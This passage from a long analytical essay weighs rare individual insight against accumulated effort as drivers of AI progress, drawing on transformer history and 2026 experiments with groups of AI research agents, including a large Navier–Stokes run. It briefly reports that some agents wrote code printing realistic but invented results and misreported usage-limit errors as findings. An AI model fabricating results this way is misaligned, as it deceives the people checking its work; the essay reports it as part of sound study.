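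Their share could understate the concentration. Mixture-of-experts, which sends each word through only part of a network, is the largest of the "other changes", and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7× and 20×, which also grow with scale. Those estimates would make mixture-of-experts a third large idea.

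Ideas like these are hard to find with small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) found that the improvements that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A thousand AI agents, each with a small computing budget, might therefore test an idea as important as the transformer and reject it.

### The case for many small ideas

Those experiments left out better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a model design from each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public data set from each of the same years. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and newer designs a gain of 3.7×. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the largest idea in the table.

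Work on training data looks more like accumulation. People write better filters, train a model on the filtered text and see whether the model improves. Patel and Han cite a comment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many such improvements by testing them. But the models in the study were small, and small models gain the most from carefully chosen text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.

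Efficiency is also a poor measure of many engineering ideas. Patel and Han argue that most design changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or stopping them from running out of memory. The transformer achieved its 352× efficiency gain only because engineers solved hundreds of such problems. Without their solutions, nobody could have trained a model at 2023 budgets, and the transformer would have looked like a much smaller idea.

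Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of 2× and occasionally of 10×. About 13 of the small ones compound to equal one of the largest, so we would need to know how common each size is to tell whether his account favors a few large ideas or many small ones. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, probably total less than 10×. Yet Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Part of the difference may be that training time also falls when engineers use the same chips more efficiently, which Byrnes counts separately.

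### Would somebody else have found the transformer?

We can't infer from the transformer's value in the table how many people could have invented it. Its central mechanism, attention, was close to being a multiple discovery. Attention lets a network weight other words by their relevance to the word it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio used it for translation in September 2014. In October, separate teams at DeepMind and Facebook published networks that looked up stored information in related ways.

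Other parts of the transformer came from earlier papers. In December 2015 a Microsoft team published the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. In June 2016 Google researchers used attention to compare pairs of sentences without reading them word by word. In May 2017 a Facebook team dropped word-by-word reading from translation by combining attention with convolution, a method from image recognition. Google's transformer paper, published that June, dropped the convolution and kept the attention.

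No other group is known to have designed the transformer independently. The Facebook team had the same aim a month earlier but chose a different mechanism. We can't tell whether it would have tried attention alone next, because Google published its design and anyone could copy it. Someone who credits individual insight can fairly say that only one of the several groups that had the parts put them together.

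Forethought argues that the transformer could not have gone unnoticed for long. By 2026, when a good transformer was 1,000× as efficient as an LSTM, even a badly built one might have been 100× as efficient, so it would have taken little research taste to notice. This is plausible, but somebody would still have had to build one and train it at a large enough scale. A delay would also have mattered less because the transformer's advantage was growing by 63% a year. If it had arrived three years late, it would have started with over four times the advantage, and the field could have made up much of the lost progress at once. Anything that people invented by working with transformers would still have come later.

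The correction to the balance between model size and training data supports Forethought's argument better. Byrnes suggests that it took until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. If so, the correction depended more on computing power than on an unusually insightful researcher.

### Independent invention and fast imitation

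Machine learning has some clear cases of independent discovery. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a method for generating new data, in December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind published essentially the same method the following month. Several people also worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, between 1970 and 1986.

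Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for multiples among 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang started with 483,809 pairs of papers that later authors seemed to use in similar ways, and filtering reduced these to 162. Only four of the remaining pairs were on the same topic, and a final check confirmed one of them as a multiple. Huang concludes that multiples are much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because researchers post their work online so quickly that potential rivals read it and build on it instead.

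That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison with physics is unfair. Huang's final check rejects a pair if either paper cites the other, whereas the physics study by Kim and colleagues counted a multiple as independent only if the authors mentioned the other paper. Co-discoverers often cite each other once they learn of each other's work. *Position* (2024), a paper urging machine learning researchers to publish negative results, gives the opposite impression of the field. It describes people in the same specialty as bound to work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions, though it does not count cases.

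Laboratories can match each other quickly, as they did with reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, and Google released an experimental one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published detailed methods within days of each other. Both had found that rewarding correct final answers worked well, without the elaborate search that many outsiders had expected. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

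These laboratories were not fully independent. Employees move between companies, and everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which may be the hardest thing to find out. DeepSeek and Moonshot are a better example of multiple discovery, because each worked out the details without the other's paper. Either way, OpenAI's insight gave it a lead of only months.

The timing also suggests that the field had become ready for the idea. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to get some answers right, so there was something to reward. The idea then led to sustained gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of gains came from later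 stages of training.

### Authors, laboratories and research taste

The transformer paper had eight authors, and DeepMind's paper on balancing model size and training data had 22, with no overlap. But Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, was also first author of the 2017 paper that brought mixture-of-experts to large neural networks for language. He then wrote two papers alone, in 2019 and 2020, that introduced other components many current models use. If good ideas were spread evenly among thousands of researchers, one person would be very unlikely to have so many.

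Shazeer's career is the best evidence for the insight model in the history of language models, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. He worked at Google, where he had colleagues and computing power that few others could use. Mixture-of-experts dates from 1991, and his 2020 change belongs to a group for which Gundlach and colleagues measured only small gains.

Comparing companies avoids some of these problems. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some companies consistently used computing power more efficiently than others, by a factor of up to 61 compared with small developers. But computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and the efficiency advantages mattered mostly for smaller models. Efficiency also varied widely among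 models from a single company, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A talented laboratory evidently doesn't produce an efficient model every time, although some of the gap must come from models built for different purposes.

Expert judgement also looks weak at predicting which papers will change the direction of research. Huang found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores for ICLR papers and a measure of how far the papers later redirected research. Rejected papers that appeared elsewhere did as well on that measure as accepted ones, but most rejected papers never appeared elsewhere, so those that did were probably better than the average rejected paper. Reviewers also look for careful work, and a careful paper may not address a promising question.

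If research taste is rare in people, it may still be possible to train an AI system to have it and then copy the system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one case of AI systems beating experts at predicting which ideas will work, but the systems only had to choose between two ideas, which is easier than thinking of a good one. The very high pay of some researchers is weak evidence that taste is rare, since a company that hires a rival's top researcher also gains knowledge of the rival's methods.

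### More researchers, more chips and more data

Submissions to ICLR rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, a 24-fold increase. The computing used to train notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year, which would be roughly 80,000-fold over the same eight years, and data sets grew too. Because all of these rose together, we can't tell from the historical record how much the additional researchers sped up progress. Estimates of the returns to research effort, discussed later, have the same problem.

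A few ideas produced most of the gains, which fits the insight model, but the histories of those ideas fit it less well. Several groups were close behind the first on attention and reasoning models, and researchers found the better balance between model size and training data soon after it began to matter. The record fits the accumulation model somewhat better, if accumulation includes computing power as well as people and knowledge.

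If a company ran a million AI researchers on the chips it already has, they could probably find many more improvements to data and engineering, though some would overlap. But if the value of the next large idea only becomes clear in training runs bigger than the company can afford, adding agents won't reveal it.

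## Controlled tests of AI research agents working in parallel

Since 2025, several teams have put groups of AI agents to work on research tasks. The experimenters can choose how many agents take part and what each one sees, whereas nobody can rerun the history of AI with ten times as many researchers. Many of the agents are exact copies of each other, so the tests bear directly on what a company would gain by running more copies. Most of the groups had a dozen or fewer agents at any one time, but one had 936.

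### A society of 936 agents

In November 2026 Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint about a research community that ran for twelve weeks with little human involvement. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how it worked. Thirty-five human laboratories set up 936 agents and gave them topics and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers for them. The agents wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server, exchanged about 9,500 messages and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments used small language models, so that anyone could check a result by running the code.

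The agents were good at finding errors. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. When agents recalculated main findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

Reviews based only on a paper's text were much less reliable. These referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were little help in telling whether a paper was still wrong. Running code worked better. An editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. About half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones overturned the paper's main conclusion.

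Easy checking helps a lab pick out the best of many runs, but it helps less with questions that no script can settle. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% wrongly treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents presented thousands of errors caused by usage limits as the "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Few new ideas

The agents most often studied continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget the old. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies of it with 166 papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. According to Maier, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies.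 Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences select papers partly for originality, and nobody selected the agents' studies. If the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and none of the rejected papers contained anything new, 22.5% of all submissions would have been original, about the same share as for the agents. But some rejected papers are surely original, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

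In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matching human preprints without knowing who wrote them. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, while the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour. These ratings deserve little weight, because the Gemini models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges the study tested failed a basic check involving scrambled words.

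The agents' overall advantage in these ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about as well as the human preprints. If the ratings are meaningful, the first laboratory's way of working mattered more than adding 34 others.

A community that accumulates knowledge should also build on its own results, forming chains in which one study cites a second and the second cites a third. The agents' chains were no deeper than random citation would have produced. Twelve weeks is a short time to build on earlier work, but these agents could finish a study much faster than people can. In separate controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much as the fully connected human groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

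Someone who credits individual insight could say that 936 researchers with mediocre taste produced mediocre ideas, and that another thousand would have produced more mediocre ideas. A supporter of the accumulation model could reply that the community was large but neither varied nor well connected, since about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models and few built on what others had found. We can't tell which is right from only one community.

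### Six agents that choose their own questions

A smaller group of agents did much better on a different kind of test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from three recent conference papers but withheld the results. They split each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

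Du and Chung's system, Station, is a simulated research community of six agents. Three ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chose its own direction, ran experiments, and could publish papers for the others to read. Du and Chung compared Station with Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one central agent assigns tasks to others, and with AI Scientist-v2, in which a central program manages a branching search through possible experiments.

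| System | Planning in a game-playing AI | Patterns in language model outputs | Memory in recurrent networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, depending on the model | 6.1–19.2% | 32.4–37.0% | 0–11.1% | 14.4–20.6% |

Resource use doesn't explain the gap. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments, and AI Scientist-v2 usually generated more text than Station. On the memory task, the GPT-5.5 version of AI Scientist-v2 generated at least four times as much text as Station and recovered nothing.

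Du and Chung decline to conclude that independent researchers beat a central planner. Station differed from the other systems in its organization, working procedures and mixture of models, and any of these could explain the result. They also always used six agents, so the results don't measure what a larger group would gain.

One experiment did isolate the combined effect of two of Station's features. A supervisor agent makes the others stick to a chosen direction for a minimum period, and Station regularly asks agents to review their own work as an outside expert would. When Du and Chung removed both features, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Agents changed direction sooner and built less on earlier discoveries. Without them, Station still recovered three times as much as the best of the other systems, so the two features account for only about a third of its lead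 on that task.

Station recovered an average of 61.2% of the findings in the first 100 of its 300 rounds, and the other 200 rounds added only 1.5 percentage points. Many of the findings it missed required agents to develop a deeper explanation from an earlier result. The agents tended to choose easier questions, such as how to improve a network's memory score, instead of asking how the memory worked.

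Their research taste was also poor by human standards. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. Most were about minor details.

The high scores call for caution because some of the models may have seen the planning paper in training, and because Chung coauthored that paper, on which Station did best. However, the other systems had the same possible advantage from training and recovered little of the paper. Chung and Du also wrote the list of findings before running any agents. Another expert scored a sample of the reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic scoring in 64 of 66 judgements.

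Du and Chung also gave Station two questions with no hidden answer. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference, such as a liking for cats, from lists of numbers written by that model. The agents found that the effect was strongest when the training method allowed an intermediate number of changes to the model. Human researchers reported the same result in a paper that came out after the agents' training data ended, so this is a multiple in which one of the discoverers was a group of AI agents. However, Du and Chung searched the agents' output by hand for promising findings, so, as with Merton's lists, we don't know how many attempts led nowhere.

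### Dividing a task among more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, varied the number of agents, though only up to four. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organization. The tasks included financial analysis, web searches, software repairs and planning in the game Minecraft. To make the comparison fair, they gave each team about the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

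On average, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but results varied widely by task and type of team. On financial analysis, the best type of team did 80.8% better, because one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On Minecraft planning, the worst type did 70% worse, because the steps had to happen in order and the teams spent their rounds discussing them. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

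Once the researchers accounted for the task and the model, the number of agents had no clear effect by itself. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teamwork will help less on any given task as the agents improve, and teams will be most useful on the tasks that remain hard.

The study tests whether dividing a fixed amount of work helps, not whether doing more work helps, but a company that doubles its agents usually doubles its total effort too. None of the tasks was open-ended research, and the best models in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are far behind those of late 2026.

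*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead measured how much text each agent processed on application development tasks. The average was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger groups, so the total grew faster than the number of agents. This is evidence that coordinating larger groups takes extra processing, but it doesn't show how much sooner they finished or how much better their results were.

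### Letting agents read earlier results

If the accumulation model is right, agents should do better when they can read what others have found. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tested this in *AgentRxiv* by building a preprint server for laboratories of AI agents, which played roles such as professor, postdoc and engineer. Each laboratory tried to find better ways of prompting a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems. Without any special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of them.

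A laboratory that could read its own earlier papers improved steadily and reached 78.2% after 40 papers. When Schmidgall and Moor removed access to those papers, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, at 73.4 to 73.8%. Access to earlier papers therefore more than doubled the improvement, from at most 3.6 percentage points to 8.0.

They then ran three identical laboratories at once, each of which could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

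| | One laboratory | Three laboratories sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Best score | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Papers per laboratory before reaching 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Cost | $92 | $280 |

At first, the laboratories lost almost nothing by working in parallel. The three together reached 76.2% after about 21 papers, compared with 23 for one laboratory alone, so they took about the same total effort but roughly a third of the time. By the end, though, they had written three times as many papers as the single laboratory and scored only 1.6 points higher. This is what we'd expect if the parallel exponent λ falls as the easy ideas run out. Schmidgall and Moor also report that the laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's experiments.

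The final difference of 1.6 points is too small to prove much. It amounts to eight more correct answers on 500 problems, and a group that writes 120 papers has more chances of a lucky high score than one that writes 40. Luck is a poor explanation for the effect of reading earlier papers, since those two runs had the same number of chances, but more runs are needed to be sure of the effect's size.

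People also had to inspect the agents' code and output before accepting a score, because some agents wrote code that printed realistic but invented results. If a company can't automate this inspection, its human checkers will limit how many laboratories it can usefully run.

### Repeated attempts and accumulated work

Extra agents can help in two ways. Sometimes each agent attempts the same problem separately. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts will succeed. The agents don't have to communicate, but someone must be able to recognise a correct answer. In other cases, no single attempt could succeed, so agents must improve on earlier agents' work.

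Shah, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured both in *GitSwarm*. Their system gives identical agents a shared record of all their work, in which several versions can develop side by side. With no planner, each new agent reads the record and decides whether to extend existing work, test it, combine it with other work or start afresh.

GitSwarm's GPT-5.5 agents solved 28 of 30 difficult proof problems with a budget of 20 work sessions per problem, and all 30 with a budget of 40. But separate attempts with a perfect checker also solved all 30 and used less computing, so the shared record was unnecessary for these problems.

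It seems to have mattered more when agents had to reconstruct whole computer programs without seeing the original code. GitSwarm's average score rose from 73.1% with 100 sessions per program to 79.4% with 500. A single agent repeatedly told to continue never scored above 65.1%. By their own reports, agents used 94.7% of all contributions in later work. Records of what they read also show them using earlier work.

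GitSwarm's identical copies built on each other's work more thoroughly than the society of 936 agents did. A likely reason is that GitSwarm's agents all worked on the same program and could test whether a change helped, whereas agents in the larger society chose their own topics. If so, a shared, measurable goal may help agents build on each other's work more than a shared server does.

These scores don't show what more agents working at once would achieve. Only five agents worked at a time, whether the budget was 100 sessions or 500, so the larger budget mostly let a small group continue for longer. Five hundred agents starting together would have had no earlier work to build on.

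METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured how much agents and human experts gained from extra time on seven AI research tasks in its 2024 study *RE-Bench*. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model has the same pattern. One possible reason is that the separate human attempts came from different people, so they were more likely to include an unusual approach. The agents in *RE-Bench* are now two years old, so the point at which humans overtake agents is out of date, but the comparison would be worth repeating with current systems.

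### Agents that improve language models

The GitSwarm tests most relevant to AI companies were attempts to design better language models. In one, Shah and colleagues gave 12 agents 72 hours to improve a variant of the transformer, once with eight chips for experiments and once with four. The models' error on new text fell from 3.147 to 2.890 in one run and 2.894 in the other. Doubling the number of chips made almost no difference, which is surprising if experiments are the main bottleneck. But each setup was run only once, and a small model needs far fewer chips than a frontier system.

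A single agent got the error down to 2.690, lower than either group did, mainly by widening one part of the model and training the model on nearly eight times as much data. The groups found a better design for the same amount of training data. That kind of improvement is usually counted as algorithmic progress, but a comparison of final scores alone would favor the single agent.

The winning design looks like a product of accumulation, since four of its six changes came from other lines of work. One began as a failed attempt to let the model use its memory of the previous word. Another agent returned to the idea 49.5 hours later and made it work by extending it to several previous words.

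In another test, an agent proposed the change that eventually won, but the group rejected it after trying it on 128 examples. Other agents later tried it on 512 examples and found that it helped. Using 128 examples ranked five of twelve pairs of models in the wrong order, while using 512 misranked only one. This is the danger Zollman described, in which a few unlucky results lead a whole community to abandon a good idea. The shared record helped by keeping the rejected idea available to other agents.

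Both tests used 12 agents, so we can't tell from them what a hundred would have added.

### How alike are the copies?

For their 2024 paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were distinct. This seemed to show that generating more ideas soon becomes pointless.

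*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, argued that different models also give similar answers. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this experiment with 15 newer models. They measured variety with an effective number of ideas:

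effective number of ideas = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers that contain each idea. Ten equally common ideas have an effective number of ten. If 90% of answers contain one idea and 10% contain another, the two ideas have an effective number of 1.4.

They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, so the original description was wrong. But the answers still varied little. Among those that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly less than if the answers had been split evenly between two. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so it exaggerates how similar models' answers usually are.

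Schaeffer and colleagues found a more general problem with how researchers detect duplicates. *Artificial Hivemind* scored pairs of texts for similarity and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they shared a subject and a style. The models' answers scored above 0.8 two or three times as often as those pairs, so some of their similarity is real. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so we can't say whether people's answers would have been more varied.

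Si, Yang and Hashimoto also used a cutoff of 0.8, though with a different similarity score. Their method kept a new idea only if it differed from every idea already on the list, so even a small error rate could exclude many new ideas. If 1% of pairs of different ideas were wrongly marked as duplicates, a new idea would have an 87% chance of matching at least one of 200 others. The true number of distinct ideas could therefore have been much higher than 200.

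Newer models may also be more varied. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a study in which 6,749 scientists judged AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that answered without first reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider one. The evidence for extreme sameness therefore comes mostly from older systems or tasks unlike research. But there is no good evidence that a thousand copies of a model would produce ideas as varied as those of a thousand people.

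### What similarity does to a large workforce

Similarity is most damaging when a lab relies on many agents to correct each other's judgement. Suppose that several agents predict how much a change will improve a model, and the lab averages their predictions. Independent errors partly cancel out, but shared errors don't. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical, then

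effective number of researchers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, ten agents are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a million are worth just under ten. Amdahl's formula gave the same figures for a job that is one-tenth sequential, because the two formulas are algebraically identical. With ρ = 0.5, a million agents are worth only two. The limit is 1/ρ, so beyond a certain size a lab gains more by making its agents' errors less alike than by adding agents.

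These values of ρ are only illustrations, but agents do share errors. Maier reports that many agents in the society of 936 ran on the same families of models and had the same blind spots, so a second reviewer could easily miss what the first had missed.

Similarity does less harm when agents are searching for an answer that the lab can check. Suppose each agent has an 80% chance of trying the obvious approach to a problem and a 1% chance of trying each of 20 unusual ones. If only one of the unusual approaches works, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten agents tries it. With a hundred agents the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost certain that one will. If each agent were equally likely to try any of the 21 approaches, a hundred agents would have a 99% chance.

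Similar agents therefore need about five times as many attempts in this example, which a company with a million copies could easily run. But more attempts may not be enough if the approach that works is out of reach for every copy, as in the apple-picking model, or if the company has to rely on more copies to recognise the right answer, because their shared errors would then limit the result again. This is one reason it matters so much whether running code can settle a question.

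### Making agents differ

The easiest way to get more varied answers from models is to ask for them. In an experiment with metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of models' answers. They argue that this works because the models could already give unusual answers but rarely did. But more varied answers are not necessarily better, and the experiment can't show whether the same method produces useful research ideas.

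Mixing models from different companies should also reduce shared errors. Station did this and performed well, but a fair test would compare a team of six agents from three model families with teams of six copies of each model, all under the same rules.

Agents with the same abilities can also divide up the work. In GitSwarm, each agent announces what it is about to try, and can withdraw if another agent is already doing it. The three AgentRxiv laboratories had no such arrangement and sometimes repeated each other's experiments. In Station, new agents work alone for 20 rounds before they can read the others' writing, which gives them time to start in different directions, as the separate pairs did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

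Rewards may also matter. Evans found that no model proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that something has no effect, unless asked. Yet in the society of 936 agents, negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Reporting a negative result is different from predicting one, but the finding suggests that a community's rules can change what its agents report. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes giving large populations of agents grants, peer review and conferences that an experimenter can adjust, which would allow direct tests of such rules.

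Training agents to have better taste could reduce the variety of their research. In the study that Evans reports, researchers also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their judgements up to 27% better than leading models did. A company could use a model like this to choose among its agents' ideas. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. If a million agents learned those preferences, each might choose more sensible projects while the group explored less.

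## Large research runs by AI agents in 2026

Most of the controlled tests used a dozen agents or fewer. In 2026 AI companies also set much larger groups to work on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These runs resemble case reports in medicine, which can show that a patient recovered after taking a drug, but not that the patient would have stayed ill without it. If 10,000 agents prove a theorem, we know that 10,000 were enough, but not whether 100 would have been. Companies also choose which runs to announce, and have little reason to publicise failures.

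### From 100 agents to 10,000

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blowups can happen. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work went like this:

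1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and decided to try it on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
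3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They proved that a blowup can happen in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems and gave them the Euler proof.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and prompted the groups with the results.
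6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 finished the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. They sent only one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their thinking separately. All the problems together took 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the actual cost at several million dollars.

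The run is consistent with almost any value of the parallel exponent λ, so it doesn't show how much the size of the final group mattered. Suppose the 10,000 agents did all their work in the last 38 hours, after the Euler proof. A hundred agents would have needed 3,800 hours, or about five months, if working in parallel wasted nothing (λ = 1), but only the same 38 hours if the extra agents added nothing (λ = 0). The run does limit the problem's serial depth, because the agents completed all the steps that had to happen in order within 88 hours.

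The number of agents was not the only change. OpenAI replaced the model partway through with a version that had trained for longer, and the later agents could work from the Euler proof and the pooled insights. The results can therefore be explained by individual insight, through the better model, or by accumulation, through the pooling.

People also made several decisions that needed research taste. OpenAI's staff saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved the agents to it, and chose when to pool the agents' insights. But they didn't have to guess whether blowups were possible, because they could have different groups of agents try to prove each answer. The run solved none of the other five open Millennium Problems, although OpenAI moved agents off them early.

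### The idea that came first

The agents had a good deal of earlier mathematics to build on. Since 2013, most mathematicians looking for blowups had relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts how Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without them. They constructed an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, and combined them into one flow that blows up. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapid ripple. The slower motion already in the fluid amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the slower motion. Just before the blowup, the ripple takes over and the next layer can begin.

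The method needs an outside force to push the fluid. Each layer requires only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one. By 2023 the pair had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Most experts had paid the force little attention. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, they usually leave it out of the equations, and some may see a proof that depends on it as a loophole.

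This history supports the individual insight model. Two people saw a possibility in a part of the problem that nearly everyone else had dismissed, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story. Their idea unlocked later work, as the 2005 breakthrough on gaps between primes did. Because the idea was already published, we can't tell whether 10,000 agents would have found it themselves.

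But once the idea was available, more than one group extended it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on the approach with help from several AI models. On 15 August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and they released the proof about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Within hours, as Tao (2026) noted, a third team published a promising candidate for an Euler blowup with no force, which it had found with a neural network but had not proved.

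The three results were different, so they aren't multiples in the strict sense. They are still a sign of overlap, since three groups were doing expensive work on closely related questions in the same week.

### The dispute over influence

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted the same method. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer, but he does not claim to know that it had.

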